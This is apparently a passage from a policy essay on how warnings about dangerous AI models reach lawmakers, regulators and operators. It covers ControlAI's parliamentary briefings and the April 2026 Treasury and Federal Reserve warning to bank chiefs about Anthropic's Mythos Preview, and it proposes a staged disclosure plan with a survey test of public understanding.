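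*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians ControlAI briefed were only somewhat familiar with AI, mainly from occasional use of chatbots. One interrupted García Martínez to ask what they could do about the problem. After that, García Martínez began to mention practical steps earlier in each meeting.

According to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, 125 politicians had signed the statement by 5 May 2026. About three full-time staff did the UK briefings, and among politicians who had not supported the campaign before a meeting, 48.5% signed afterwards. Two debates in the House of Lords followed. In March, a cross-party group of MPs also proposed giving a minister the power to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency, though the Commons had not considered the proposal when lgonza wrote.

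That is a lot of attention for a small staff, but the figures come from ControlAI and its allies. lgonza belongs to a group that works with ControlAI, and acknowledges the conflict of interest. lgonza ranks the campaign among the fastest in recent British politics, but the ranking depends on what one counts. Of the signatories, 93 sat in the UK Parliament, so ControlAI recruited about six parliamentarians a month over 16 months. The People's Pledge, a 2011 campaign for a referendum on EU membership, recruited roughly seven MPs a month (87 in about 12 months), although its issue was already familiar.

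García Martínez also wrote that the message was spreading faster and faster. But Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, still put the number of supporters at "more than 125" on 30 July. Growth may have slowed, or Ahmed may have used an old figure.

A signature is also weak evidence of understanding. The statement begins by citing Nobel Prize winners, scientists and chief executives, so a politician could sign it out of respect for them. Those who accepted a meeting were probably already more interested in the subject. Someone who has learned about the risk of extinction from superintelligence may still not know whether a developer can recall published weights. ControlAI could test whether its meetings improve understanding by listing 200 parliamentarians it has not met, inviting a random 100 to meetings first, and asking all 200 the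 same five factual questions afterwards.

The briefings mostly reached people who do not run the government. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, ministers had at least 530 AI-related meetings with the industry and about one with ControlAI, according to lgonza's count. A minister is more likely than an ordinary MP to have to respond when a developer announces a dangerous model.

### How the Mythos warning spread

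Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The same day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to an urgent meeting at the Treasury. According to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026), the two officials wanted to make sure the banks knew about the possible risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions.

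OODA Loop's *Powell, Bessent discussed Anthropic's Mythos AI cyber threat with major U.S. banks* lists the chief executives of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo among those at the meeting. They were already in Washington for a board meeting, so it was easy to gather them quickly. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that White House adviser Kevin Hassett later confirmed the meeting with Bessent and Powell on television.

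The warning came from officials whom bank executives take seriously, and it concerned systems the banks could start protecting at once. But large banks already have large security teams. A credit union or a water utility had to rely on the news, a trade body or an adviser. A memo from the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), described the model as a risk for all companies, but it appeared eight days after the meeting.

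Amodei also gave the warning to officials in Washington in April. Over the next three months, the Trump administration set up voluntary testing and intervened in the releases of Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6. The warning probably contributed to all of these actions, though officials also had later evidence, such as the Amazon report on Fable 5's safeguards.

Governments elsewhere depended more on what Anthropic would share. AISI ran its own tests, so British officials could check the company's warning themselves. Anthropic reportedly discussed the model with the EU. The company began admitting organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing in June, about two months after the first partners joined.

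#### What people misunderstood

Officials have not published their reasoning, so the evidence for what they misunderstood comes from their statements and actions.

David Sacks said Amodei had described Mythos Preview to people in Washington as a "cyber weapon". The term may be Sacks's paraphrase, but it is misleading either way. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and the skills that could help an attacker also help people repair software. Competitors will also build models with similar abilities even if a government locks this one up as it could a weapon. Ahmed made a related mistake in July by calling Mythos one of Anthropic's "cybersecurity products".

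Many people also seem to have treated the danger as specific to one company's model. Bessent and Powell included similar models in their warning, but the headlines named only Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed later that month, so a bank that had prepared only for Mythos would have prepared for the wrong thing.

The June directive against Anthropic suggests that officials misunderstood marginal risk. If Anthropic's tests of the Amazon technique were right, officials noticed that Fable 5 could do something dangerous but did not ask how much risk it added beyond that of existing models.

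The April warning went out of date when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June. Ahmed, in a column at the end of July, still mentioned only that Mythos was too dangerous for general use. A reader could easily have concluded that the public had no access to anything similar.

### A communication plan for one release

Suppose a developer plans a restricted release of the hypothetical hacking model from earlier examples. The developer could inform people in the following order, with dates that depend on how dangerous the model is.

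| When | Whom to tell | What to tell them | What to withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks before | Government testers and security officials | Full test results, a comparison with available models, and the proposed access list | Partners' confidential data |
| 6 weeks before | Maintainers of software in which the model found flaws | Checked reports on their own software, with a suggested fix | Flaws in other people's software |
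| 2 weeks before | Operators of critical systems, including small ones | Which attacks will become easier, and what to do first | Working exploits and the location of unrepaired flaws |
| Announcement | Legislators, journalists and the public | One plain page, the system card and an outside tester's results | Attack methods and jailbreaks that still work |
| Monthly, and after any major change | Everyone above | New competitors, failed safeguards, repairs and plans for wider access | Details that would help attackers before users have installed fixes |

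A developer that takes part in the voluntary US review can use the first step to prepare for it. The developer should tell officials in other affected countries at the same time, unless the law prevents this. It can reach small operators through trade bodies and the suppliers that maintain their systems, since a town's water utility may have nobody who reads AI companies' announcements.

A leak becomes more likely as more people know in advance, so the developer should have the public page ready before it tells the first large group. If the news gets out early, the developer can publish the page that day instead of leaving people to guess.

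Everyone should get the same core facts, even if some groups also get technical details. For this model, the developer might explain on the page that the model can attack small networks with weak security, that two available models can do part of the same work, and that the developer expects competitors to match it within six months. The page should also include the date of the next update. The developer can publish most of the withheld details once users have had time to install the repairs, and should also announce when it will do so.

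#### Checking whether people understood

Before the announcement, the developer can pay an independent survey firm to test the public page, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. The firm randomly assigns 200 people to read the draft page and another 200 to read a standard press release. It then asks both groups about hypothetical situations, such as "A rival publishes the weights of a similar model next month. Does this restriction still protect you?"

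Suppose 60% of the people who read the draft answer correctly, compared with 42% of the others. With groups of this size, the 18-point difference has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the draft almost certainly helped. But 40% of its readers still answer incorrectly, and their explanations would show which sentence to rewrite.

The firm should also ask people how confident they are in each answer. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of warnings about health chatbots, measured people's trust in the chatbots separately from their confidence in judging when to rely on them. If a page makes readers more confident but not more accurate, the developer should not publish it.

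Whether defenders act on a warning is a better measure of its success than whether they can explain it. The developer could ask operators whether they completed the first recommended step within two weeks and, if not, what stopped them. If most understood the warning but had nobody to install the updates, a clearer message would not help, and the developer or the government should pay for technical support instead.
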